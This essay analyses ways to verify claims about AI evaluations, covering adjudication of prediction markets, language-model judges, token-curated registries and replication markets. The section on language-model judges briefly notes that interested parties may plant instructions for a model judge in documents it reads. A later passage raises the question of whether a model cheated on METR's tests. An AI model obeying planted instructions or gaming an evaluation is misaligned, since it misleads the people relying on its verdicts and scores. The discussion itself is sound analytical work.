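Most other betting platforms decide outcomes themselves. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes the process at Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, where staff check each result against a source named in advance and a review committee handles unclear cases. Customers know whom to blame for a mistake, but they have to trust a single company, and staff must review every market. Polymarket has also decided outcomes itself on rare occasions by overruling UMA.

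Another option is a named panel of experts. In the market for credit default swaps, which pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt, committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has occurred. Because they trade in the market, they have expertise that anonymous token holders may lack, but they also usually have positions in it. According to a16z crypto, critics accuse these committees of secrecy, inconsistency and conflicts of interest, much as they accuse UMA.

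Automatic data feeds remove personal judgement. A contract on the price of bitcoin, for example, can read the price from sources named in its rules. This is fast and cheap, but it works only if a published figure settles the question. The source may also be late or wrong, or someone may tamper with it. One contract on when a US government shutdown would end used a government website as its source. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

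Liu and colleagues would keep the vote but let anyone post a bond and appeal the result to a trusted reviewer. The payout would stand, but the reviewer could slash everyone who had voted for a false answer and use the money to compensate the victims. Unlike under UMA, attackers would then risk their tokens even if they won the vote. The proof that manipulation is unprofitable assumes that someone always appeals a manipulated result and that the reviewer is always right. The design therefore still depends on a trusted reviewer, although the reviewer would rarely have to act.

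#### Language models as judges

a16z crypto suggests using a language model instead. The creator of a market would specify the exact model and prompt before trading began, and a record on the blockchain would prevent later changes. The model would have no bets or tokens of its own, and traders could study its habits beforehand.

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the final result in 89.6% of cases, and the worst in 71.4%. These figures measure agreement with UMA, so a model that repeated one of UMA's mistakes would have been counted as correct. The researchers relied on a prompt to keep the models from using information published after the decision, so some may have found the result online.

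Kota tested three small or older models on 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, giving each the same search results. The best model was right 82.4% of the time. Combining the three models' answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy only to 83.4%, because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. Letting them debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, because models often switched away from a correct answer when another model gave a different one with high confidence.

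If errors fell evenly on true and false claims, an honest evaluator would lose about one disputed bond in six at 83.4% accuracy. When all three models agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time, which would reduce the loss to about one bond in 47. They agreed this way on only 47% of the questions, and Kota would send the rest to people. Current models would probably do better, but disputed cases are likely to be harder than the average Kalshi question.

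People with money at stake would also try to influence the judge. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) warns that they may publish misleading evidence or put instructions to a language-model judge in documents it will read. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a language-model judge whose rulings can be appealed, but concedes that the judge remains a central point of failure. In disputes about AI models, the judge would also have a conflict of interest if it came from the company that made the claim or from a competitor.

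#### Polymarket's redesign

In October 2026, Polymarket announced new software that can take answers from UMA, the data-feed provider Chainlink and other sources. The Block gives 2 November as the tentative date for moving new markets to it. Liu and colleagues' paper, which appeared that month, still describes Polymarket as settling disputes through UMA, but its data stop before June, so it doesn't show whether the change happened on time. The redesign may move simple price questions to data feeds. Since UMA remains one of the sources, questions such as what counts as a permanent peace could still end in a token vote.

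### If the dispute were about an AI evaluation

Some disputes about AI evaluations would resemble the one over the Iran deal. If a bond on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score didn't name the harness, a challenger could use a different one and get a lower score that was just as genuine. No judge could then settle the dispute from the test results.

Other disputes would depend on evidence that few voters could assess. Anyone can look at a photograph of a jacket or read a short memorandum, but to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in METR's tests, a voter would have to read long transcripts of software work and understand what each task was meant to measure. Some of the evidence, such as hidden test questions or a closed model's weights, might also be secret, so voters couldn't share links to it on Discord.

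Adding more voters helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 voters each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a plausible mistake reduces each voter's chance to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Voters who can't judge the evidence may also look for another Schelling point, such as the developer's own announcement or a well-known researcher's opinion, and the vote would then mostly measure the reputation of the developer or researcher.

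Careful checking would also cost far more than it does on Polymarket. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, rewards of up to about $120 attract enough voters for 99% of the markets that could be secured, assuming voters spend an average of $1 each on checking. The required reward rises in proportion to that cost, so if each voter had to spend $20,000 repeating an evaluation, the $120 would become $2.4 million. The voters could all rely on one re-run instead, but they would then be trusting whoever carried it out.

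A small expert panel would be cheaper and better informed. But members without a stake in the result would be hard to find, since many of the people who can assess a frontier model work for a developer or depend on developers for access. Scout's choice between informed judges and independent ones would probably be harder to avoid here than on Polymarket.

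## Can token holders keep a trustworthy list of evaluations?

Readers who can't check an evaluation might rely instead on a list of evaluators they can trust. A committee could keep the list, but readers would then have to trust the committee. In 2017, Mike Goldin's *Token-Curated Registries 1.0* proposed letting token holders vote on the list, because their tokens should become more valuable if the list is good.

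Goldin's example is a list of colleges whose graduates, on average, pay off their debts within ten years. Students consult the list, colleges want to be on it, and token holders decide which colleges to include. UMA's voters instead judge bets on other people's markets and maintain no list.

### One evaluator's application

Suppose a registry lists reliable AI evaluators, and evaluator X wants to join. The token trades at $1, the minimum deposit is 10,000 tokens, and the winner of a dispute receives half of the loser's deposit. Under Goldin's rules, the application would go like this:

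1. X deposits 10,000 tokens. If nobody objects within, say, two weeks, X joins the list, and its deposit stays locked for as long as it remains there.
2. Someone who considers X unreliable challenges the application and also deposits 10,000 tokens.
3. Token holders submit secret votes and reveal them later, with one vote per token. Holders of 120,000 tokens vote to reject X, and holders of 80,000 vote to accept it.
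4. X loses its deposit. The challenger gets his own deposit back plus 5,000 of X's tokens, and the majority voters share the other 5,000, or about 4.2 cents for each token they voted with.

X can also face a challenge at any time after it has joined the list, and the same steps then apply.

| Participant | X is rejected | X is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| X | loses $10,000 | gains $5,000 |
| Challenger | gains $5,000 | loses $10,000 |
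| Majority voters, together | gain $5,000 | gain $5,000 |
| Minority voters | 0 | 0 |

The majority earns the same amount whichever way it votes, so the payment gives voters no direct reason to vote correctly. Any incentive to do so has to come from the token's price.

Goldin notes that a challenger should be at least two-thirds sure of winning under these rules, because he risks $10,000 to gain $5,000. If the winner receives a share *w* of the loser's deposit, the required confidence is 1/(1 + *w*). Raising the share to 80% lowers the threshold to 56% but leaves the voters only a fifth of the deposit.

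This leaves out the cost of checking whether X is reliable. If repeating one of X's evaluations costs $20,000, no sensible challenger will do it for $5,000. Even a challenger certain to win would profit only if the deposits exceeded $40,000.

### Does a good list raise the token's price?

Goldin argues that a good list attracts readers, which makes more candidates want to join. They have to buy tokens for their deposits, and this pushes up the token's price. Bitcoin wouldn't work as the voting token because its price would hardly react to the quality of one list, so voters would do best to reject every candidate and keep the deposits.

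He admits that holders of the registry's own token face the same temptation, but he expects them to resist it because nobody pays to join an empty list. In the example, rejecting a reliable X earns the majority 4.2 cents per token, so it is profitable unless losing X lowers the token's price by more than about 4%. If the list has 50 other evaluators, losing X may not lower the price that much.

Challengers face a similar choice. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018) show in *Token Curated Registries* that someone who owns *t* tokens may gain from challenging a good candidate if accepting it would raise the token's price by less than *Dw*/*t*, where *D* is the deposit. This threshold is 10% for a challenger with 50,000 tokens and 50% for one with 10,000, the least a challenger can own. Challengers with the smallest stake in the list therefore have the most to gain from frivolous challenges.

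Individual voters may not weigh the two effects. A voter with too few tokens to change the result bears any fall in the token's price however he votes, but he collects a share of the deposit only if he votes with the majority.

The benefits of careful work are also spread across all holders. Suppose the tokens are worth $5 million in total and keeping out a bad evaluator preserves 1% of that, or $50,000. A holder with 5% of the tokens gains $2,500, so she won't pay $20,000 to investigate. Only a holder with more than 40% would, and a registry with an owner that large would be little different from a company.

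More basically, the argument works only if readers notice whether the list is any good. Graduates eventually find out whether they are still in debt, but readers of AI evaluations might never learn that a score was inflated, which is why they wanted a list. The token's price would then depend on the list's reputation, and a holder who discovered cheating could lose money by exposing it. If a successful challenge earned $5,000 but the scandal cut the token's price by 10%, someone with $100,000 in tokens would lose $5,000 overall.

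### Both verdicts can be stable

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari analyse a later version of the design, in which minority voters also lose some of their tokens. They find that once someone has challenged a candidate and more than two people are voting, there are two stable outcomes: everyone votes to accept or everyone votes to reject. As in UMA's votes, voters do better by siding with the expected majority, even if X is excellent and they expect the majority to reject it. Dropping the penalty wouldn't change this, because the majority would still share the deposit.

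If a candidate would raise the token's price, all holders are better off when everyone accepts it, so they might all do so. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari stress that nothing guarantees this. Since good candidates can be rejected, the final list may even depend on the order in which candidates applied.

In the model, the wrong outcome can be stable even though everyone knows exactly how good the candidate is. The proof assumes that no single voter has enough votes to change the result. Such a voter might get a good candidate accepted, but the registry would then depend on one person.

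### The price of an informed vote

The economist Alex Tabarrok dropped the assumption that quality is known. In *When Can Token Curated Registries Actually Work?* (2018), a note for the startup Wireline, he assumes that a voter can pay *C* for information that is right with probability *p*. The majority voters share half of the deposit *D*. If *N* voters buy the information, each earns about *pD*/(2*N*) on average, whereas a voter who flips a coin earns half of *D*/(2*N*). Research therefore pays only if

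*D* > 2*NC*/(*p* − ½).

If research gives voters information that is right 90% of the time, the deposit must be at least five times the cost of the research for one voter to do it, and at least fifty times for ten voters.

A lazy voter can often do better than a coin flip. If four in five challenges succeed, someone who always votes to reject will be in the majority about 80% of the time without reading anything. The ½ in the formula then becomes 0.8, and the required deposit is four times as large.

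| Cost of checking an entry | Deposit for one informed voter | For ten informed voters | For ten, if a lazy rule is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $5 | $50 | $200 |
| $200 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| $20,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $4 million |

If research doesn't pay, voters look for another Schelling point, such as a shared prejudice. Tabarrok concludes that registries are likely to work when good information is cheap, and that making it cheaper often matters more than adjusting the voting rules. He also objects to voters duplicating each other's research. If ten voters each repeated a $20,000 evaluation, they would spend $200,000 to learn what one trusted tester could have told them for $20,000.

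### Should large holders have more votes?

Goldin gives large holders more votes because they have the most to lose from a bad list. *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* (Tsoukalas and Falk, 2020) tested this reasoning in a model where each voter has a private, imperfect estimate of a product's quality. The platform averages the estimates, weighted by tokens, and its tokens are worth more the closer the average is to the true quality.

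If every voter is perfectly strategic, weighting votes by token holdings doesn't reduce accuracy, because small holders exaggerate their estimates and large holders tone theirs down by just enough to cancel the weights. But if even one voter reports what she believes, the platform can no longer reach the best possible accuracy, and each additional truthful voter lowers accuracy further.

When voters are truthful and equally well informed, one vote per person always does at least as well as one vote per token. For example, if one of a hundred voters has half the tokens and the others share the rest equally, the token-weighted average of their votes is about as noisy as a simple average of four votes.

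Token weights can help if the better-informed people also own more tokens. In an example with two truthful voters, one better informed than the other, token weighting helped for only about 40% of the ways to divide the tokens. It could hurt even when the better-informed voter had more tokens, if she had too many.

Tsoukalas and Falk find that large holders put more effort into research because they own more of the benefit, and that they would work just as hard with a single vote each. Their model concerns numerical estimates and doesn't include forfeited deposits, and they consider it less suitable for yes-or-no decisions. It is therefore more relevant to a registry that rates evaluators than to one that only admits or rejects them.

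One vote per person also requires knowing who the people are. Entriken notes in *Token-Curated Registries, the Uses and Exploits* that anyone can open as many blockchain accounts as they like, so an anonymous registry has to count something scarce, such as money.

### Keeping the votes secret

Voters normally reveal their choices publicly after the vote. Crites, Maller and colleagues (2020), in *Reputable List Curation from Decentralized Voting*, worry that voters with business ties to a candidate could face bribes or retaliation. This would be a serious problem for AI evaluators, who depend on developers for access and might hesitate to vote publicly against a developer's preferred tester.

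Crites and colleagues' system keeps individual votes secret permanently. Voters register in a first round and cast encrypted votes in a second, and anyone can then compute the total without decrypting any ballot. They prove that outsiders learn nothing beyond what the total reveals and that nobody can break the rules undetected, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A first version cost about 12 cents per voter on Ethereum, and they expected an improved version to cost no more than 24 cents.

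A unanimous result still reveals every vote. The system is also designed for small groups of known voters, so it suits a panel of evaluators better than a large group of anonymous token holders. The proof concerns secrecy and counting, so it doesn't make the voters better informed.

### adChain's list of honest websites

The first working registry of this kind was adChain, which went live in April 2018. It listed websites with real audiences so that advertisers could avoid paying for fake ones. In *adChain Registry*, Gutierrez (2018) reports that staff of MetaX, the company behind adChain, said existing lists belonged to companies with interests of their own, and that some advertising networks let publishers pay to be included.

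MarTech's *MetaX launches a blockchain-based whitelist of websites* reports that the token cost 6 cents at launch and that a challenge required at least 100 tokens, or $6. By Tabarrok's formula, a $6 deposit gives one voter a reason to spend at most $1.20 on research, assuming the research is 90% accurate. That might pay for a quick look at a website but not an analysis of its traffic.

MetaX counted at least 100 participants in the first week. People could vote more than once by spending more tokens or using several accounts. A MetaX executive told MarTech that "the community is watching" and might eventually throw out anyone who did this.

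Tabarrok reports that adChain's voters rejected Facebook and The New York Times as real publishers. He thinks they did so because each voter correctly guessed that most of the others disliked the two companies. He gives no vote totals, and the motive is his inference. Anyone could have confirmed in seconds that The New York Times is a real publisher. Making facts easy to check is evidently not enough to ensure accurate votes if voters have something easier to agree on.

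This is one anecdote from the first year of an experiment. Neither MarTech nor Gutierrez measured how much fraud the list kept out, so adChain's usefulness to advertisers remains unclear.

In *Token Curated Registries*, Jain and Applebaum (2018) found only a few registries in operation in September 2018, none of meaningful size, although more than a dozen projects were considering one. They work for Multicoin Capital, an investment firm, and expected most registries to lose out to ordinary lists kept by companies with a public reputation. In Civil's registry, token holders decided which news publishers could join its network. It was still running when Crites and colleagues wrote about it in 2020.

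There is better data on DAOstack, a platform for organisations whose members make decisions by voting. Like registries, these organisations relied on financial rewards to get people to vote well. *The rise and fall of DAOstack* examined all 92 of them and found that most were small and short-lived. The voting system worked, but the economic incentives were ineffective, and users interviewed for the study reported problems with cost and complexity.

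### Ways to cheat a registry

The most direct attack is to buy enough tokens to outvote the holders who take part in each vote. If the tokens are worth $1 million in total and holders of a fifth of them vote, the attacker would have to spend slightly more than $200,000, plus whatever the purchase adds to the price. Goldin calls this a madman attack because it destroys the value of the attacker's own tokens, but a business that the list could harm might find it worthwhile. The remaining holders could respond by copying the list to a new registry that leaves out the attacker's tokens. Readers would then have to decide which copy to trust, because a token vote can't settle that question.

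An attacker can win with fewer tokens if other people vote carelessly. If he controls 20% and the rest split evenly, his side gets 60%. Goldin uses the same arithmetic to argue that careless voting does little damage, because a small group of diligent holders can swing the vote to the correct result. That is true only if the diligent holders have more tokens than the attacker.

Copying other voters takes even less effort. Entriken describes how a third party could offer to vote on behalf of many holders and promise that they will be in the majority. As more holders accept, the promise becomes safer and anyone voting needs to know less about the entries. In the extreme case, research takes so much effort that everyone follows the first vote to become public, so that vote alone decides the result.

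Spammers submit many bad entries in the hope that some get through. If nobody challenges an entry, the spammer loses only the temporary use of the deposit. By the same calculation as for a bond, an evaluator who expects $100,000 in extra business and deposits $10,000 gains from spamming unless voters reject more than 91% of the bad entries. A larger deposit helps, but it also shuts out honest applicants with little money. Because the deposit is a fixed number of tokens, a fall in the token's price makes spam cheaper and gives holders less reason to care about the list.

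An evaluator could also build a good record, join the list and then start selling favourable reports. Goldin calls this registry poisoning and expects holders to watch for it, so they have to keep paying for checks. His rule on minimum deposits makes the problem worse. If the registry raises the minimum, anyone can remove a listing whose deposit is now too small, but the evaluator gets that deposit back, so a cheat who waited for an increase would lose only the listing.

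Finally, people can profit from buying tokens early. Goldin hopes that investors will buy tokens, improve the list and sell at a higher price. An investor could also just promote the list without improving it.

The problem is worse if a registry sells shares in individual entries at a price that rises with each sale. Suppose the first share in entry X costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents and so on. An early buyer pays $50.50 for the first 100 shares, and a follower pays $150.50 for the next 100. If the early buyer then sells his shares back, he receives $150.50, and the follower's shares are worth $50.50. The early buyer's $100 profit comes entirely from the follower and doesn't depend on X's quality. A bot that detects a well-known expert's order and buys first can make this profit without assessing X. Selling all shares at the same price would remove this profit, but it would also remove the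 reward for finding good entries early.

### Attempts at repair

The penalty for minority voters was meant to discourage careless voting. Without a penalty, a voter in the example who flips a coin earns 2.1 cents per token on average, and one who predicts the majority correctly 80% of the time earns 3.3 cents. If minority voters lose 5% of their tokens to the majority, the coin-flipper's average falls to about 1.3 cents and the better predictor's rises to 5 cents. The penalty rewards predicting the majority, and it encourages research only if research is the best way to do that.

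*Enhancing Engagement in Token-Curated Registries via an Inflationary Mechanism* (2018) proposes increasing participation by giving newly created tokens to the majority voters. If a registry issued 10% more tokens this way, a holder with 1% of the supply who did not vote would be left with 0.91%. This gives holders a reason to vote, but they can still vote at random without evaluating the entry. The paper also assumes that every entry is objectively good or bad, so it does not address the hardest cases.

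Other proposals use extra information about entries or voters. *Token-Curated Registry with Citation Graph* describes a registry whose entries can cite one another and reports an experiment in which the incentives worked, though each user had exactly one entry. According to Crites and colleagues, Ito and Tanaka suggest basing voters' rewards partly on their reputation. Reputation-based rewards could help a registry of evaluators if somebody occasionally established the truth independently. Otherwise, voters would earn their reputation by agreeing with the majority.

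Entriken doubts that any fixed set of rules can last, because the right deposit depends on the token's price, the cost of checking and the value of being listed, and all of these change. The rules therefore need continual adjustment, and adChain let token holders vote on changes. Goldin warned that one bad vote could do lasting damage. If trolls won a vote to set the deposit for proposing rule changes to zero, they could flood the system with proposals to keep it there.

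### What a list of AI evaluations could contain

Jain and Applebaum, much like Tabarrok, concluded that registries can work only if the facts are public, objective and easy to verify. Gitcoin, a funding platform for public goods, also recommends them mainly for observable qualities. Both are judgements about the design rather than findings from registries that lasted.

Some facts about AI evaluations fit this description. A registry could list reports that name the exact model and harness, or evaluators who publish their protocol before each test. If a voter can check an entry in ten minutes, at a cost of perhaps $20, then by Tabarrok's formula a $1,000 deposit is enough to pay ten informed voters. But readers could do these checks themselves, so the list would mainly save them time.

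An entry such as "Evaluator X is reliable" would be far more useful, but much harder for token holders to judge. It covers reports that X hasn't written yet, and testing it means repeating expensive evaluations, often on models that voters can't access. Deposits of $1 million would make it worthwhile for ten voters to investigate, but few non-profit evaluators could afford them. The token market may also be too small to prevent a takeover. If 50 evaluators each deposited $10,000 and these tokens made up half the supply, all the tokens would be worth $1 million. A developer who stood to gain that much from one favourable report could afford to buy control of the list.

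A registry could instead give a few dozen known evaluators one vote each, hide their votes with Crites and colleagues' method, and pay for independent re-runs out of membership fees. It would then be an accreditation body, and it could take deposits in dollars. But its members would be judging their own competitors, so they should not get a share of the deposits they vote to confiscate.

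## Can a prediction market show which results would hold up, and how cheaply can it be moved?

Traders in a prediction market only estimate what a later test will find, whereas adjudicators and token holders have to decide whether a claim is false. Traders can make their estimates before anyone pays for the test. If the estimates are good, readers could use the market's prices to judge which AI evaluations to doubt, and the people running a verification scheme could use them to choose which ones to re-run. The best evidence that this can work comes from psychology and economics, where researchers have bet on whether other people's experiments would replicate.

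### Betting on other people's experiments

A replication repeats a published experiment with new data, usually from more participants. It normally counts as a success if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. In a replication market, a contract pays $1 if the replication succeeds, and its final price serves as the forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed betting on scientific claims in 1995.

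Anna Dreber and colleagues published the first large trial in 2015, with markets on 41 replications of psychology studies. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes the three trials that followed, which covered 18 economics experiments, 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and another 24 psychology studies. The organisers recruited researchers through mailing lists and blogs, asked them for forecasts in an unpaid survey, and then let them trade for about two weeks.

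Gordon (2019) pooled 103 results from the four trials. The markets correctly predicted whether 75 of them (73%) would hold up, and the average survey answer was right about 66%. Gordon also compared Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The markets scored 0.192 and the surveys 0.205. Both methods beat guessing, but the markets were right about only about seven more results than the surveys, which may be luck.

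A more recent trial was less encouraging. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), 16 of 28 replications (57%) succeeded, while the markets had predicted a success rate of 70% and the survey 65%. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43, but the 95% interval ran from 0.07 to 0.69. The researchers call this suggestive evidence and conclude that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting it.

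DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a much larger test in a programme called SCORE. From August 2019, a team called Replication Markets ran markets on 3,000 social-science papers, in ten rounds of about 300. People traded with play money, but the most accurate forecasters were to share more than $100,000 in real prizes, according to *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019). In the first round, 218 active traders made 1,729 trades, or fewer than six per claim.

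*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the forecasts with the results of 37 replications. The markets predicted 73% of the results correctly. A second team, repliCATS, had groups discuss each paper and then combined their estimates, which were correct for 68% of the results, a difference of about two papers. Given one paper that replicated and one that didn't, each method would rate the one that replicated higher 76% of the time.

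These markets did surprisingly well given how thin they were. One trader finished first in six of the ten market rounds after skimming each paper for about two and a half minutes, so much of the useful information must have been easy to find. An AI evaluation also offers some easy clues, such as how many questions it used and whether it names the harness. But these may predict whether a re-run will reproduce the result less well than the clues in a psychology paper predict whether it will replicate.

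If computer programs could forecast well, they could cheaply supply thin markets with traders. SCORE also tested automated methods, including markets populated by bots. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that these systems could not tell replicable claims from the rest. Newer programs have since competed in a public challenge, but the latest round covered only 41 claims, and the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* warns against drawing strong conclusions about calibration from so few.

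### Settling a random few

SCORE could afford to check only a small fraction of its 3,000 papers. It planned about 100 replications with newly collected data and about 150 with existing data from elsewhere. A market on AI evaluations could use the same design:

1. An organiser collects several hundred evaluation claims and states for each one what result of a re-run would confirm it.
2. Traders bet on all of them for a fixed period.
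3. After trading ends, a public lottery picks a few claims.
4. Independent testers re-run those evaluations.
5. Bets on these claims pay out according to the results, and the organiser refunds all other bets.

Checking 300 claims at $20,000 per re-run would cost $6 million, while checking a random 5% of them would cost $300,000. Traders don't know which claims will be re-run, so they have some reason to price every claim carefully.

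This reason is weaker than in an ordinary market, though. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and a trader believes it has an 80% chance of paying. If she buys 1,000 contracts, she expects to earn $200 if the claim is certain to be re-run, but only $10 if the lottery has a 5% chance of picking it. To expect $200, she would have to buy 20,000 contracts and lock up $12,000 until the re-runs are finished. If the market instead multiplied gains and losses on the chosen claims by 20, she could expect $200 from 1,000 contracts, but she would still have to deposit $12,000 to cover her possible losses.

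The lottery also has to be unpredictable. Liu, Gordon and colleagues point out that traders who can guess which studies will be tested may concentrate on those and neglect the others.

An organiser might prefer to re-run the claims that the market rates as doubtful. Suppose half of 100 claims are false and the market classifies 73% of both the true and the false ones correctly. Re-running the 50 claims rated doubtful would expose about 37 of the 50 false ones, while re-running a random 50 would expose about 25.

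However, if a low price makes a re-run more likely, traders can influence which bets pay out by moving the price. A decision market is designed to prevent this. Every claim keeps some chance of a re-run, and the organiser divides gains and losses by that chance. Gains and losses are multiplied by five for a claim with a 20% chance and by fifty for one with a 2% chance, so a trader's expected profit doesn't depend on which claims the organiser is more likely to re-run. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tested whether such a market could choose studies for replication.

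In 2020, Liu, Gordon and colleagues proposed prediction markets on AI research. Traders could bet on whether the original code gives the same result again, whether the method also works on other data, or whether someone who rebuilds it and tests it on new data reaches the same conclusion. Re-running code is relatively easy, so forecasts add little there. They are more useful for the third question, which takes the most work to answer.

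The question traders bet on matters a great deal. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE's researchers repeated the original analysis of 143 papers on the same data and got precisely the same result for 54% and approximately the same for 74%. When they collected new data for 164 papers, 49% held up. The different measures of credibility were only weakly related. A high price on an exact re-run of an AI benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of how the model would do on fresh questions.

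### A market maker that always trades

If only a dozen people follow a claim, a buyer may wait days for a seller. Many small markets therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and covers its losses with a sponsor's money. One well-known design is Hanson's logarithmic rule.

Let *y* and *n* be the numbers of "Yes" and "No" contracts that the program has sold. It charges for each trade by the change in

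*C* = *b* ln(*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*)),

where *b* is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses. The price of one more "Yes" contract is then approximately

*p* = *e*^(*y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*)).

Each purchase of "Yes" raises this price, and each purchase of "No" lowers it. Since 1 − *p* equals *e*^(*n*/*b*) divided by the same sum, *C* can also be written as *n* − *b* ln(1 − *p*). Buying "Yes" leaves *n* unchanged, so moving the price from *p* to *q* costs

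*b* ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

With *b* at $100, moving the price from 20% to 80% costs $100 × ln 4, or about $139, and buys 277 contracts. If 20% was the right probability, these contracts are worth about $55 on average, so the buyer expects to lose about $83. In general, if the original price *p* was right, the expected loss is

*b*[*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))].

For small moves, this grows with the square of the distance, so a small push costs almost nothing.

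| Move | Cost with *b* = $100 | Expected loss with *b* = $100 | Expected loss with *b* = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | $11 | $0.50 | $50 |
| 20% to 50% | $47 | $19 | $1,927 |
| 20% to 80% | $139 | $83 | $8,318 |

A larger *b* makes the price more expensive to move, but it raises the sponsor's maximum loss in the same proportion. If trading starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln 2, which is $69 when *b* is $100 and $6,931 when it is $10,000.

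A manipulator will accept an $83 loss if the higher price is worth more than that to him elsewhere. For example, a developer might be about to lose a $1 million customer who doubts a safety claim. If hearing that traders give the claim an 80% chance would reassure the customer, the developer would gain far more than $83 by moving the price.

The usual reply is that other traders will correct the price because they can profit from it. Someone who knows that 20% is right can push the price back down and expect to earn the $83 that the manipulator loses. Each time the manipulator pushes it back up, he expects to lose another $83. Keeping the price false can therefore cost far more than setting it once, but only if another trader notices and has better information.

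Random settlement weakens this protection. If the organiser refunds bets on 95% of the claims, the manipulator expects to lose only about $4, and the person who corrects him expects to gain about the same. To restore the original incentives, the organiser would have to make *b* 20 times as large or, as before, multiply gains and losses by 20.

### What 817 small pushes did

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) tested how well traders correct prices on Manifold, a betting site with about 10,000 active users at the time. Users bet in mana, a currency that cost a dollar per 100 and could not be turned back into cash, though they could donate their winnings to charity and compete for places on a leaderboard. Prices were still quite reliable, with events priced near 40% happening about 40% of the time.

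Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi selected 817 yes-or-no markets, many of them about politics, wars or AI. Each market had at least 10 traders, and the average was 27. They left out new markets, whose prices jump around, and markets closely related to others in the sample. They randomly pushed each market's price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5 points or left it alone. No push cost more than 200 mana, or $2. They then compared the average price in the markets they had pushed up with the average in those they had pushed down.

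| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | about 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

By the sixtieth day, 46 of the markets had settled, and the bets had no detectable effect on their prices. In the remaining 771, the gap was 5.9 points. Because the direction of each bet was random, differences between the markets are very unlikely to explain a gap this large. Rasooly and Rozzi had also registered their design in advance, in *Experimental evidence on price manipulability* (2023).

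Traders corrected some markets faster than others. In a week, the gap closed by 33% in markets with an above-median number of traders and by 17% in the others. Total trading volume made a similar difference (31% against 19%). The gap closed by 51% in markets with recent trading and by 19% in those without. It closed by 47% if Metaculus, another forecasting site, had published an estimate for the same question, and by 23% if it hadn't.

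These comparisons are less certain than the main result. Only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random. But all of them point in the direction their model predicted. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the gap closed in a week.

Real money doesn't seem to have made much difference to how far prices recovered, although the sample is too small to be sure. Manifold briefly offered markets in sweepcash, which users could exchange for dollars at about one to one, less a 5% fee. From December 2024 to February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices in 110 of these markets up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the two groups started at 8 points and shrank, but prices in the group pushed up stayed higher throughout the six days with complete data.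 Among markets with recent trading, 43% of the gap closed, similar to the 51% in markets that used mana, Manifold's play money.

In their model, traders don't bet enough to reverse the whole push because they dislike risk and have limited money. In a simulation with 11 traders who disagreed widely and ignored the price when forming their opinions, only about 40% of the push disappeared.

Traders may also learn from the price. Suppose a trader who thought a result had a 50% chance of holding up gives equal weight to her own estimate and the market price. If someone pushes the price to 55%, her estimate rises to 52.5%, so she has less reason to bet against the new price. If everyone relied entirely on the price, nobody would correct it.

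Rasooly and Rozzi think they may have underestimated the danger of manipulation, since they made only one bet per market and a real manipulator could make several. They also expect, but did not test, that a price change of the same size would last longer in a market with more money in it, because it costs more to reverse and looks more like the bet of someone with good information.

### Why other manipulators failed

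Earlier research had mostly found that manipulation fails. In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders extra if the price ended up high. The other traders allowed for this by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market was as accurate as it was without manipulators.

Hanson and Oprea offered a theoretical explanation in 2009. A manipulator loses money to better-informed traders, which makes researching the question more profitable. In their model, if other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants, he can make the market more accurate on average. This depends on other traders being able to learn the truth at a reasonable cost.

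Outside the laboratory, Colin Camerer placed large bets on random horses at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 US presidential election. On Manifold, someone spent about $2 to push a price from 4% to 95%, and 40 minutes later it was back at 4%.

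The results probably differ partly because the other traders had opinions of their own in some markets but not in others. Racegoers see similar races every week and probably agree roughly on what the odds should be. Laboratory participants receive private clues about the answer. But a Manifold user who sees a price of 55% on a question about next year's politics may have no particular reason to think it should be 50%.

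The size of the push also matters, because traders earn more by correcting a large one. A jump from 4% to 95% is obviously wrong, and under the logarithmic rule with *b* at $100, a trader who knows that 4% is right expects to earn about $271 by reversing it. A trader who knows that 50% is right expects to earn only 50 cents by reversing a push from 50% to 55%. A careful manipulator would therefore prefer a small, plausible push if that is enough for his purposes.

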